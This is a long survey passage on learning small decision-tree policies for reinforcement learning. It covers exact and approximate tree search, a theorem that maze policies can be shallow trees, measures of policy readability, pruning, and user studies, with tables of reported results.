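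*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) isolates the effect of bad advice with a road 50 units long. Lane 1 is safe but gives 10% less reward per unit than lanes 2 and 3, where potholes are scattered at random and each one hit subtracts 5. An expert who knows where every pothole is switches between lanes 2 and 3 to avoid them and earns nearly 50.

A tree needs many tests to do the same. A tree with no tests should stay in lane 1 and earn 45, since staying in lane 2 would hit about 17 potholes and earn about −33. VIPER trains its trees to copy the weaving whatever their size, so the shallow ones do badly. A method that learns from the reward can find that staying in lane 1 is best for a tree that small.

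Copying the expert perfectly avoids these losses but makes the tree much larger. Vos and Verwer also ran dtcontrol, a program that turns a policy into a tree that takes the same action as the policy in every state. For 3D navigation, in which a robot crosses a 5×5×5 grid and may vanish in any cell, dtcontrol's tree has 68 tests, while OMDT's earns the same return with 7. The extra 61 tests would matter only if the robot could start elsewhere.

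### Learning a tree by trial and error

OMDT needs the probability of every transition, while VIPER needs only an expert and a simulator. Several methods are designed to learn a small tree from reward using only a simulator.

*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019), an early method, grows the tree while the agent acts. It adds a test only if doing so would raise the estimated return by more than a threshold. The threshold falls slowly until a test is added, then resets. In a robot-navigation task, its trees got more reward than those of an older tree-growing method, with about a tenth as many nodes. But it considers only one test at a time, so it could fail on problems like XOR.

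Topin and colleagues designed the question-asking method that failed so often on the two-by-two grid. The agent receives a small penalty for each question. At first it knows only that each measurement lies between 0 and 1, and asking whether one is above 0.5 halves its range. Because the agent's choices depend only on these ranges, researchers can train a neural network to make them and then write out its policy exactly as a tree. During training, a second network sees the full state and estimates future rewards.

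This worked well with one of the learning algorithms tested. On a production-planning task, the trees had an average depth of 3.9, compared with 6.0 for VIPER's trees with the same return. On the pothole road, their return was 49.2, compared with 46.3 for VIPER's trees at a similar depth.

In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) then tested the method on seven tiny classification tasks, each with 16 points that a tree of depth 2 could classify perfectly. Standard deep reinforcement learning could not reliably find the best trees. A version that stored the policy in a table and calculated every value exactly always found them, but replacing either the table or the exact calculation with a neural network made it unreliable.

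One difficulty is that asking a question lowers the agent's reward immediately and raises it later only if the right questions and moves follow. Early in training the agent hasn't found that sequence, so it learns not to ask and often ends up with a tree that has no tests. Kohler and colleagues found an algorithm that provably gets close to the best tree for classification. The proof assumes that a classifier's answers don't affect which inputs come next, so it doesn't extend to sequential problems.

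### Training a tree like a neural network

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) train the tree directly with PPO, an algorithm normally used to train neural networks. At each test in the tree, their method, SYMPOL, keeps a score for every measurement and uses the one with the highest score. Each test gives a yes or no when the agent acts, but during training the algorithm treats these hard choices as smooth so that it can calculate how to adjust the scores and thresholds. A neural network helps estimate future rewards during training but is not part of the final policy.

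Small changes can destabilize such a tree, because a new test at the top sends many states down different branches. Marton and colleagues therefore increase the amount of experience they collect before each update as training goes on. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) lists as an advantage that SYMPOL leaves the reinforcement-learning algorithm unchanged, so it should work with other gradient-based algorithms.

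The table compares SYMPOL with trees trained by a form of DAgger to copy a neural network. Higher is better on every task.

| Task | SYMPOL | Copied tree, depth 5 | Copied tree, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |

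SYMPOL's trees average about 50 nodes, slightly fewer than the copied trees of depth 5 and far fewer than those of depth 8, which average 292. VIPER's weights made little difference at these sizes. On the lunar lander, VIPER scored −200 at depth 5 and −169 at depth 8.

Marton and colleagues say that SYMPOL has no "information loss", meaning that the tree they train is the tree that acts. Training may still miss a better tree of the same size. On the lunar lander, the network earns 298 points more than SYMPOL's tree, and nobody knows how much of that difference such a tree could recover. OMDT can't be used to find out because the state is continuous. Marton and colleagues suggest that tests on one measurement at a time suit physical motion less well than grids. On one grid task with lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the network 0.760.

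Marton and colleagues also show how a readable policy can expose a flaw. In a grid where the goal and the lava never moved, SYMPOL's agent reached the goal every time. Its tree showed that it had learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava, without looking for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural networks trained on the same grid failed in the same way, but no one could have foreseen this from their numbers. Training a new tree with the goal and lava in random places solved the problem.

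### Larger problems with a weaker guarantee

*SPOT* returns to problems with a known model and tries to handle more states than OMDT can. It works in rounds:

1. Calculate the value of each state under the current tree.
2. Find the tree that looks best if those values apply from the next step onwards.
3. Make that the current tree and repeat, then keep the best tree from all the rounds.

With the later values fixed, each state's contribution depends only on the action the tree gives it. The search can therefore treat the states separately and split the work among processors. On a model of the FireWire communication protocol with 4,093 states, a standard solver needed 11,528 seconds for one round, and *SPOT*'s own search needed 16 seconds on ten processor cores.

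Solving each round exactly doesn't guarantee the best tree overall. The paper proves that the method reaches the optimum only if a tree of the chosen size can represent an optimal policy, in which case using a tree loses no performance. The experiments also gave every state equal weight, as the ventilator researchers did, and limited each round to five minutes. *SPOT* can therefore find good trees, but unlike OMDT, it can't measure how much performance is lost by using one.

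The table shows scores for trees of depth 3 after an hour. In the last column, *SPOT* started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes.

| Problem | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT from OMDT's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.774 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | −1.014 | −1.008 | −1.016 |
| Tiger and antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
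| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| CSMA 2-4 | 7,958 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 0.000 |
| FireWire | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
| WLAN 0 | 2,954 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| WLAN 1 | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The version that starts from OMDT's tree does worse than OMDT on three of the nine problems, although the paper describes it as consistently better. Its reported 506% gain on CSMA 2-2 is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029. The only large improvement at this depth is on FireWire. There are more at depth 4, such as a rise from 0.38 to 0.997 on WLAN 1.

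These scores aren't comparable with those of Vos and Verwer. OMDT scores −1.01 in tic-tac-toe here and 0.43 in their paper. The extra hour of running time can't easily explain such a large difference, so the two papers probably set up or scaled the problem differently.

### From small trees to decision sets

None of these papers gives an exact method for decision sets. Topin and colleagues leave other readable formats to future work. Kohler and colleagues expect that their agent could also test whether a measurement lies within a range, which would make its policies more like the boxes used in hyperbox search.

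OMDT's results still limit the performance loss for decision sets, because any tree of depth 3 can become a decision set of seven rules and a default. Each rule lists the tests on the way to one leaf, so it has at most three conditions, and the default covers the eighth leaf. These rules don't overlap, and the set gives the same action as the tree in every state. The loss for decision sets of this size is therefore at most 0.05 on the seven problems where OMDT proved its tree optimal. It could be lower than for trees, since decision sets can also use overlapping rules. The conversion works only if conditions can use thresholds, such as "column 3 or lower", unlike the single-bin conditions in the HIV study.

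An exact search for decision sets also looks possible in principle. The visit counts in OMDT don't depend on the policy being a tree, so researchers could keep them and replace the tree constraints with variables that record which rules cover each state. They would also need constraints for the default and the tie-breaker, which trees don't have.

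## Mazes in which a shallow tree is provably optimal

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that every maze with box-shaped obstacles has an optimal policy that is a shallow decision tree. If depth is the measure of readability, an interpretable policy in these mazes involves no loss of performance. The proof covers a whole family of problems, whereas Vos and Verwer measured the loss from using a small tree on one problem at a time, and only where their solver finished. Rudin's earlier examples against a necessary trade-off were all single predictions, so this result extends her argument to sequential decisions.

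### The maze and the theorem

In two dimensions, the maze is an endless grid of points with k rectangular obstacles and one goal. At each step, the agent tries to move one point up, down, left or right. It can walk along the edge of an obstacle but not through it. If it tries to enter one, it stays where it is, and the attempt still counts as a step. An optimal policy reaches the goal in the fewest steps from every starting point. In d dimensions, the obstacles are d-dimensional boxes, and the agent has 2d moves, one in each direction along each axis.

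The theorem is that some optimal policy is a tree of depth O(log k + 2ᵈ), meaning its depth grows at most in proportion to log k + 2ᵈ. For a fixed number of dimensions, 2ᵈ is a constant, so doubling the number of obstacles adds only about one question per axis. The tree's tests are linear, so they can compare a weighted sum of coordinates with a threshold, as in "is x + y at most 12?", whereas each test in Vos and Verwer's trees uses a single measurement.

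The proof gives a depth of about d log k + 2ᵈ, which can exceed the stated bound when d and k are both large. The difference doesn't matter for two- or three-dimensional mazes.

### Sliding a path onto the lines

The proof of the two-dimensional case extends the vertical and horizontal edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, then adds one line in each direction through the goal. This gives at most 2k + 1 lines in each direction, which divide the maze into rectangular cells. No obstacle has an edge inside a cell, so each cell is either completely blocked or completely free.

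At least one shortest path turns only where these lines cross, except in its first few steps. Suppose a shortest path has a vertical stretch at x = 7, and the nearest vertical lines are at x = 5 and x = 9.

- If the path comes in from the left and leaves to the right, sliding the vertical stretch to x = 5 makes the horizontal stretch before it 2 steps shorter and the one after it 2 steps longer. The total stays the same.
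- If the path comes in from the left and leaves to the left, sliding the vertical stretch to the left shortens both horizontal stretches. The original path can't have been a shortest one.

The slide never hits an obstacle, because no obstacle has a vertical edge strictly between x = 5 and x = 9. Horizontal stretches can be moved onto horizontal lines in the same way. The agent can start anywhere, so it first walks to a corner of its cell, which adds no steps if it picks the right corner.

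The idea of sliding appeared earlier in *Shortest Path Queries in Rectilinear Worlds* (de Berg, van Kreveld and colleagues, 1991), a paper on finding shortest paths among boxes in any number of dimensions. Mansour and colleagues reach the same conclusion by working backwards from the goal, and they add the decision tree.

The endless maze is now a finite problem whose states are the crossings. The agent can move between neighbouring crossings unless an obstacle blocks the way. A standard shortest-path algorithm computes V(c), the number of steps from each crossing c to the goal.

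### Finding the cell and choosing a corner

The tree then works in three stages:

1. Compare the agent's x with the middle vertical line. If the agent is not on that line, discard the half of the lines on the other side and repeat.
2. Do the same for y with the horizontal lines.
3. For each corner c of the agent's cell, add the distance to c and V(c). Go to the corner with the smallest total.

In a small example, the goal is at (0, 0) and one obstacle covers x = 2 to 5 and y = −2 to 4. The vertical lines are at 0, 2 and 5, and the horizontal ones are at −2, 0 and 4. An agent at (8, 1) is to the right of every vertical line and between y = 0 and y = 4, so its cell has two corners, (5, 0) and (5, 4). The shortest path to the goal goes under the obstacle from (5, 0) and over it from (5, 4), and takes 9 steps either way. The agent is 4 steps from the first corner and 6 from the second, so the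 totals are 13 and 15, and it should go under.

Anywhere in this cell, comparing the two corners means testing whether y is at most 2. In any cell with four corners, comparing two corners on the same side also tests a single coordinate. Comparing opposite corners tests x + y or x − y, which is why the theorem allows linear tests.

The agent needs to search the tree only once. After it reaches a crossing, the solution to the small problem gives each subsequent crossing on the way to the goal.

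### Simple and complicated optimal policies

The proof relies on there being many shortest paths. With no obstacles, an agent 10 columns to the right of the goal and 10 rows above it has 184,756 of them. One optimal policy goes left until x = 0 and then down, which a tree can express with a single test. Another goes left when x + y is even and down when it is odd. It reaches the goal in just as few steps, but a tree that tests one coordinate at a time would need 100 leaves to describe it on the 10 by 10 block next to the goal, because neighbouring points always have different actions.

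A program that solves an MDP usually returns just one optimal policy, which may not be a simple one. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial for the MDP solver Storm, gives an example from Orchard, a board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The tree for Storm's own optimal policy has 15 layers. A much smaller tree exists, which roughly amounts to picking whichever fruit has the most left. Finding it required both letting the tree test which fruit has the most left and letting the search choose a different policy.

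*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) extends the program that Vos and Verwer used to copy policies exactly. On a model of computer processes competing for a shared resource, the old version produces a tree with 171,373 nodes, while the new version produces a tree with one. Nearly all the nodes in the old tree record choices that don't affect the result.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) makes the general version of this argument for prediction. When many models are about equally accurate on a dataset, a simpler one may be among them, and researchers could try to establish that it exists before looking for it.

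Combining actions from different optimal policies can produce a policy that isn't optimal, though. In an example from Kinská and colleagues, the agent only has to reach the goal eventually. From either of two states, it can go directly to the goal or move to the other state first. Every choice looks optimal, since the agent can still reach the goal afterwards, but a policy that always moves to the other state goes back and forth forever. This can't happen in Mansour and colleagues' mazes, because each step carries a penalty of 1, so every optimal move brings the agent one step closer to the goal.

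### Nineteen questions and 40,000 cells

With 100 obstacles, the maze has up to 201 lines each way. It takes eight questions to locate the agent among the vertical lines, eight more to locate it among the horizontal ones, and three comparisons to choose between four corners. A person could therefore work out the best move in about 19 questions.

The whole policy is much harder to read. The lines enclose up to 200 × 200 = 40,000 cells. Every free cell needs at least one leaf, and the points on the lines need separate leaves. *SPOT* treats limits on depth and on the number of leaves as two ways to keep a tree simulatable. The two limits are nearly equivalent for trees of depth 3, but a tree of depth 19 with yes-or-no tests can have more than half a million leaves. Kinská and colleagues count a tree as explainable if it has at most 15 nodes, the size of a full tree of depth 3, and the maze tree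 is thousands of times larger.

Low depth is also easy to get. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, a tree of depth 20 can exactly copy any policy, even one that a neural network learned. Ten yes-or-no questions find the agent's column, ten more find its row, and the leaf for that square gives the policy's action. But this tree has up to a million leaves, so it is really a lookup table. The theorem's tree is better because its depth depends on the number of obstacles rather than the size of the maze, and because its policy is optimal. But a reader who wants to know what the policy does in general would have much the same problem with it as with the lookup table.

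A decision set would make this worse. Each leaf would become a rule, such as "if x is above 5 and y is between 0 and 2, go left" in the small maze. Most of the questions leading to a leaf are redundant, since only the nearest line on each side matters. A rule therefore needs at most four limits and three corner comparisons, and anyone can check it against a map. But there would be tens of thousands of rules, and 40,000 rules would fill 800 pages at 50 to a page. Someone looking for the rule that applies might have to read about half of them. Sorting the rules by position would help, but the sorted list would work like the tree's index.

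Many of these rules are unnecessary. Mitchell (1992), in *L1 Shortest Paths Among Polygonal Obstacles in the Plane*, divides the free space into regions. From every point in a region, a shortest path goes next to the same obstacle corner. There is at most one region per corner, so 100 separate rectangles give about 400 regions instead of 40,000 cells. Chen and Wang (2012), in *Computing L1 Shortest Paths among Polygonal Obstacles in the Plane*, build such a map faster, and finding a point's region still takes time proportional to the logarithm of the number of corners.

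Most of the 40,000 cells therefore come from the grid in the proof, not from the maze. However, an awkwardly shaped region may need several rules to describe it. An exactly optimal policy also has to steer around nearly every obstacle, so even the shortest decision set for this maze would probably have at least a hundred rules.

### Is a tree interpretable because it is a tree?

In their 2025 work on rewriting policies as programs, Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues infer interpretability from the policy's form, and ask, "But how can they ensure that such trees are interpretable?"

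Mansour and colleagues state that they measure depth. Depth limits the work needed to follow one decision, so their claim is right if simulatability means being able to follow a single decision. A skeptical reader can choose any starting point, answer 19 questions and check the result on a map.

People can also learn something from a tree that is too large to take in at once. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues this for a 29-node tree that swings up a pole on a cart and balances it. Readers may not be able to interpret the whole tree, but they can see that two of its branches mirror each other, and can check properties of the policy. Similarly, an engineer could examine just the branch of the maze tree that covers one part of a warehouse, or have a computer confirm that the move chosen at every crossing leads to a crossing closer to the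 goal.

This reply isn't enough to defend the title's claim that there is no trade-off at all. The policy does have a short description: walk to the corner of your cell that gives the shortest total route, then follow the arrows. But that describes the algorithm that built the tree, and the reader would still need the table of distances to use it. A map with arrows would probably be easier to understand than either the tree or the rules. Mansour and colleagues' work is purely mathematical, so it doesn't test whether people understand any of these. On Kohler and colleagues' two measurements, the tree should do very well on time per action and badly on policy size.

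### More dimensions

The depth is small only in low dimensions, because a cell in d dimensions has up to 2ᵈ corners to compare. The table gives the figures for 100 obstacles.

| Dimensions | Questions to find the cell | Comparisons between corners | Enclosed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 24 | 7 | 8 million |
| 5 | 40 | 31 | 320 billion |
| 10 | 80 | 1,023 | about 10²³ |

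In ten dimensions, a person might have to answer 1,103 questions to follow a single decision, so the policy isn't simulatable in either sense. Nobody could build the tree either, because the algorithm would have to solve a shortest-path problem with about 10²³ crossings.

Mansour and colleagues propose a partial remedy for cases where most of the agent's starting coordinates are zero. They add a line at zero on every axis. If only n coordinates are nonzero, the agent lies on a line in all the others, so its cell has at most 2ⁿ corners. An agent in ten dimensions with two nonzero coordinates would have to compare at most four corners. This shortens the path through the tree but does not reduce the number of crossings.

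De Berg and colleagues show that a smaller structure is possible by keeping only the crossings that lie on certain edges of the boxes. In the plane, these are the corners of the rectangles. The structure's size grows roughly as (k log k)ᵈ⁻¹ instead of kᵈ, but its lookup time grows as (log k)ᵈ⁻¹, which in high dimensions is far more than d log k. It is also a complicated set of nested searches, which a person would find harder to follow than a tree. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether a shallower tree exists or whether some mazes need this depth.

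### Slippery floors

The theorem also covers one kind of noise, in which the agent fails to move with the same probability α at every step, whatever its position or action. Each successful move then takes 1/(1 − α) attempts on average. If α is 0.2, that is 1.25 attempts, so a 20-step route takes 25 steps on average and a 24-step route takes 30. The best route doesn't change, because the average number of steps grows by the same factor for every route.

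Slipping sideways is different because the agent can end up in a cell it didn't choose. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a small maze in which each move has a 10% chance of taking the robot to an unintended neighbouring cell. The maze has only one optimal policy, which takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, about 4% more.

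A problem with noise can still have more than one optimal policy to choose from. On some of their other test problems, Andriushchenko and colleagues found an optimal policy that fits a tree of depth 2, although the one Storm returned did not fit even a tree of depth 5.

Accepting a small loss can also make the tree much smaller. Kinská and colleagues give the example of a robot on a hillside that has to reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle. Each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south. A tree that copies one optimal policy exactly has 33 nodes. Leaving out choices that don't matter, such as those in places the robot never reaches, cuts this to 21 nodes with no loss. If the chance of success may fall by up to 0.001, five nodes are enough to send the robot up to the top edge, right to the border, and then down. This route has a risk of sliding back into an obstacle on the way up,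 which the larger trees do more to reduce.

Mansour and colleagues' policy could do much worse in a maze where touching an obstacle ended the episode, as falling into a hole does in Frozen Lake. Its routes run along the edges of obstacles, which would then be the most dangerous places to walk. In their mazes, these routes are harmless because bumping into an obstacle wastes only a step.

They suggest that drug dosing in intensive care could be modelled as a maze, with unsafe doses as obstacles. Doctors can choose the next dose, but they can't be certain how the patient will respond. The theorem requires the result of every successful move to be certain, so it doesn't show that a shallow tree would be optimal for real patients.

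### Boxes, straight moves and free turns

The shape of the obstacles matters because the lines have to separate free space from blocked space exactly, and a diagonal wall would cut through cells. A staircase of 1,000 small boxes could replace the wall. Finding the agent's cell would still take only about 22 questions, but there could be 4 million cells.

The sliding argument also depends on the agent moving along one axis at a time. If it could move in any direction, sliding part of its path sideways would usually change the path's length. De Berg and colleagues note that finding shortest straight-line paths among solid obstacles is NP-hard in three dimensions, while the version with boxes and moves along the axes can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of dimensions.

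Turning carries no penalty in these mazes, but a real robot has to slow down to turn. De Berg and colleagues add a fixed penalty for each turn and show that sliding still works. The best next move can then depend on the direction the robot came from, so they store a separate copy of each crossing for each direction of arrival. A tree would then have to test the robot's direction as well as its position.

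## Comparing forty thousand policies on reward and readability

In 2025, Kohler and colleagues, who questioned whether the maze trees are interpretable, tried to measure how readable policies are. They trained about 40,000 policies on 16 tasks and compared each policy's reward with two rough measures of how hard it would be to read.

### Fifteen kinds of student

The tasks were eight small control problems, such as Mountain Car and LunarLander, four simulated robots and four Atari games. In the games, the agent receives the positions of objects instead of the picture on the screen. For each task, Kohler and colleagues took an existing neural network as the expert and fitted 15 kinds of student to its actions:

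- a linear policy, which computes weighted sums of the measurements
- decision trees of five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes
- trees of the same five sizes whose tests can combine measurements, as in "is x − y at most 3?"
- neural networks of four sizes, all tiny by usual standards

They repeated this many times with plain copying, DAgger, and DAgger with VIPER's weights. About 35,000 of the policies are for the control problems, 5,000 for the robots and 400 for the Atari games, so there is the least evidence for the hardest tasks.

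DAgger clearly beat plain copying on the control problems and the robots. The students almost always matched the expert on the control problems, but the average student fell short of it on the robots and the Atari games, even with the best copying method. Small networks did best on the control problems, and trees did best on Atari.

### Writing every policy out in full

The first measure is the time a computer takes to choose one action, a proxy for the effort of following one decision. The second is the size of the program in bytes, a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

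Both depend on how someone has written the program, so Kohler and colleagues first rewrite every policy as plain Python code that does one operation at a time. In Mountain Car, a weak car in a valley has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The usual program for this task contains one call to a ready-made prediction function, which looks the same for every policy. Written out in full, one linear policy computes three scores from the car's position p and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest:

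- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

If the car is at −0.5 and rolling left at 0.02 (v = −0.02), the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. If it is rolling right at 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. At that position, the policy mostly pushes the car the way it is already rolling, which builds up speed.

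Without the rewriting, measurements for policies of the same kind were almost identical whatever the policies' size, because they mostly captured the surrounding software. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, that their trees took 236 microseconds per action in a standard software library and 79 as plain Python.

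### What the two measures miss

A computer multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 about as quickly as it checks whether 0.02 is above zero, but most people take longer to do the multiplication. The time measure therefore probably makes linear policies and small networks look easier to follow than they are.

The size measure has a different weakness, since replacing "s[1]" with "velocity" makes a program longer in bytes but much easier to read. Neither measure reflects whether the inputs mean anything to the reader, and in the MsPacman trees of Qian and colleagues they did not. Kohler and colleagues also point out that a program with loops has no fixed length once the loops are written out, because the number of repetitions can change from one state to the next.

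The measures agree with some earlier findings. Trees take less time per action than networks, and people in user studies also found trees easier to understand. But a network can be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters, which fits Lipton's remark that a compact network may be more transparent than a deep tree. Kohler and colleagues also used a solver to prove that networks never take certain actions in certain ranges of states, and the proofs took longer for networks that scored worse on the two measures. This is useful evidence about how easily machines can check a policy, but they didn't run a new test with people. Because the measures are meant to settle disputes about what researchers already believe, agreement with those beliefs is fairly weak support for them.

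Decision sets were not among the 15 kinds of student, and they would probably score poorly on the time measure. A balanced tree with 30 leaves reaches an action in about five tests. A set of 30 rules with two conditions each may need up to 60 checks, because another rule could still match after the first one does. The Stanford students did well with a decision set partly because they could read each rule separately, which neither measure reflects. Adding decision sets to the comparison should be easy, since the measurements don't depend on how a policy was learned.

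### A network for the lander, a tree for Pong

Kohler and colleagues compared reward with readability by keeping the policy of each kind with the highest reward on each task and running it for 100 new episodes. No kind was best on every task. A small network gave the best trade-off on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong.

The LunarLander result may reflect how readability was measured more than how readable the networks are. With eight input measurements and four actions, a network with two layers of four units has 76 adjustable numbers and needs 64 multiplications to choose an action. That is very little work for a computer, but few people would call the network readable.

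On Pong, only policies below a certain complexity solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can prevent overfitting. As with the HIV rules, allowing larger policies can't lower the best possible return, so the more complex policies must have failed because of their training or the kind of policy used.

None of the student policies solved Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. Its state has 180 variables, while Pong's has 20. Across all the tasks, the number of state variables was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be. In a statistical model of the results, it accounted for 81% of the total importance in predicting time per action and 36% in predicting program size.

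Part of this relationship follows from the form of linear policies, which have a weight for every combination of variable and action, even if most of the variables are useless. That makes 6 weights for Mountain Car, 120 for Pong and 3,240 for Seaquest. With only 16 tasks, it is also hard to separate the effect of the number of variables from everything else that makes Seaquest harder than Mountain Car.

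The 2024 work gives a reason to think that Seaquest may have a readable policy. Many variables in these games never change, such as the horizontal position of the paddles in Pong, and removing them cut Seaquest's variables from 172 to 54. Kohler and colleagues then tested programs with 64 nodes on eight Atari games, including Seaquest. The programs matched or beat the expert on six games, and Kohler and colleagues describe the scores on the other two as comparable. The two results are compatible because the later study required a fixed score of 2,000, while the earlier one compared each program with its own expert, which may have scored less.

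Much of this success came from tests on the difference between two variables. In Pong, a player mainly needs to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle. One test on the difference between their heights is enough to determine this, while tests on one height at a time can only approximate it with many thresholds. Without such differences, no tree came close to the expert on the Atari games, even with many nodes. A decision set limited to single-variable conditions would have the same problem, and adding differences as features would be an easy fix.

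### Cutting a tree down after training

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with a large tree that copies a network and then remove branches. Their most successful method works as follows:

1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the nodes with the fewest visits.
3. Measure the return again. If it has dropped too far, undo the removal, split the batch in half and try each half.
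4. Merge neighbouring leaves that name the same action, and repeat.

The return may fall by at most a fixed fraction of the original in one step, and it may never go below a fixed floor. These limits matter because a rarely visited branch can be crucial, for example if it stops a robot from falling. But they protect only against emergencies that happen during the test episodes.

The starting trees had at most 1,024 leaves. They roughly matched their networks' reward on most tasks but earned much less on two of the robots, with 5,023 against 8,898 on HalfCheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 on Walker2d. On the standard LunarLander, the tree earned more than its network, 233 against 149.

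The table shows some stages of the pruning for a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power. The network earned a return of 262, and 200 counts as solving the task.

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The 32-leaf tree scores about 30 points lower than the 1,024-leaf tree but still passes the threshold. It was pruned from the 116-leaf tree, which scored far lower, so some of the removed branches seem to have hurt performance. How much to trust this depends on the number of test episodes. With standard deviations this large, a gap of 68 points would be convincing after 100 episodes but could easily be luck after ten. Picking the best score from a long series of pruned trees also favors lucky ones, so the chosen tree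 should be tested again on new episodes.

Thirty-two leaves are few enough to study, though the rules still fill a fairly long page. On cart-pole, the method also cut a tree from eight leaves to six without any loss. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by counting leaves and defer tests with people to future work.

Another way to simplify a policy is to train a soft tree and harden it afterwards. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) uses trees with soft splits like POETREE's, which ordinary gradient methods can train. To get a readable tree, it likewise keeps only the measurement with the largest weight in each test, makes the test a strict yes or no, and gives each leaf one action. It does the same for decision lists.

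| Policy | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Wildfire tracking | StarCraft II battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Readable tree | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Readable list | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Tree fitted to recorded actions | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

Hardening barely lowers the tree's score on cart-pole but lowers it by 186 points on the lunar lander. The list loses nearly all of its score in StarCraft when hardened. Training optimized the soft version and nothing afterwards adjusted the readable one, so these losses don't show that good readable policies are impossible. Marton and colleagues designed SYMPOL to avoid this problem. On every task, Silva and colleagues' readable policies still beat a tree fitted once to recorded actions.

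### Asking people to use the policies

Silva and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments in which people worked through policies for a sequential task. Fifteen participants each used a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network for cart-pole. For each policy, they worked out what it would do in five states, then rated how understandable and usable it was.

The participants rated the tree and the list well above the network, and they finished faster with either one. Silva and colleagues had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic easier, which gave it an advantage in the comparison. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

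Silva and colleagues report ratings and times, but not how many predictions were right. Their tests compare the tree and the list each with the network, not with each other, so they don't show which of the two is easier to use. The policies also differed in quality, since the readable tree balanced the pole almost perfectly and the list didn't. Above all, following a policy through five given states doesn't test whether a person can say what the policy does in general.

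Newer studies have not gone much further. In a 2024 study by Kohler and colleagues, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four methods on how well they could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it acted for the right reasons. The tree programs got the highest ratings on all three, but the ratings are expert opinions about one game. Qian and colleagues' MsPacman study also recorded response times and trust, but it used only one tree, so it can't show whether another format would have worked better.

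None of these experiments asked participants to find and correct a fault in a policy, though this may be the most important use of readability for someone responsible for a policy.

### A readable tree that chases a target

Even a policy that people can follow step by step may behave unpredictably. In his Delft bachelor's thesis, *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, Polenciuc (2025) trained decision trees on records of simulated robots. Each tree predicts the recorded action from the robot's state, the time, and a target for the reward still to come. A high target is meant to make the tree choose the actions that led to high rewards. After each step, the reward just earned is subtracted from the target.

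On a scale from 0 (the low reference score) to 100 (the high one), the average results over nine datasets were:

| Size limit | Single tree | One tree per joint |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 3 or 8 leaves | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Depth 5 or 32 leaves | 10.7 | 10.5 |
| Depth 20 and 1,024 leaves | 29.3 | 38.1 |
| Depth 30, any number of leaves | 63.6 | not tested |

An ensemble of 1,000 trees scored 76.8, so trees small enough for people to read recovered at most 14% of its performance. A tree with eight leaves can produce only eight combinations of joint movements, which is very few for a running robot. The training method may also have lowered the scores. It copies recorded actions without DAgger's corrections, and when the records contain different actions for similar states, it predicts their average. Of the same three robots, the 64-node programs from 2024 matched their experts on HalfCheetah but failed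 on Hopper and Walker2d.

Polenciuc then varied the target for a one-legged hopping robot while keeping everything else about each tree the same. In one run, a tree scored 113.5 with a starting target of 0.90 and 58.6 with a target of 0.85. In another, lowering the target from 1.00 to 0.85 raised the score from 27.5 to 97.8.

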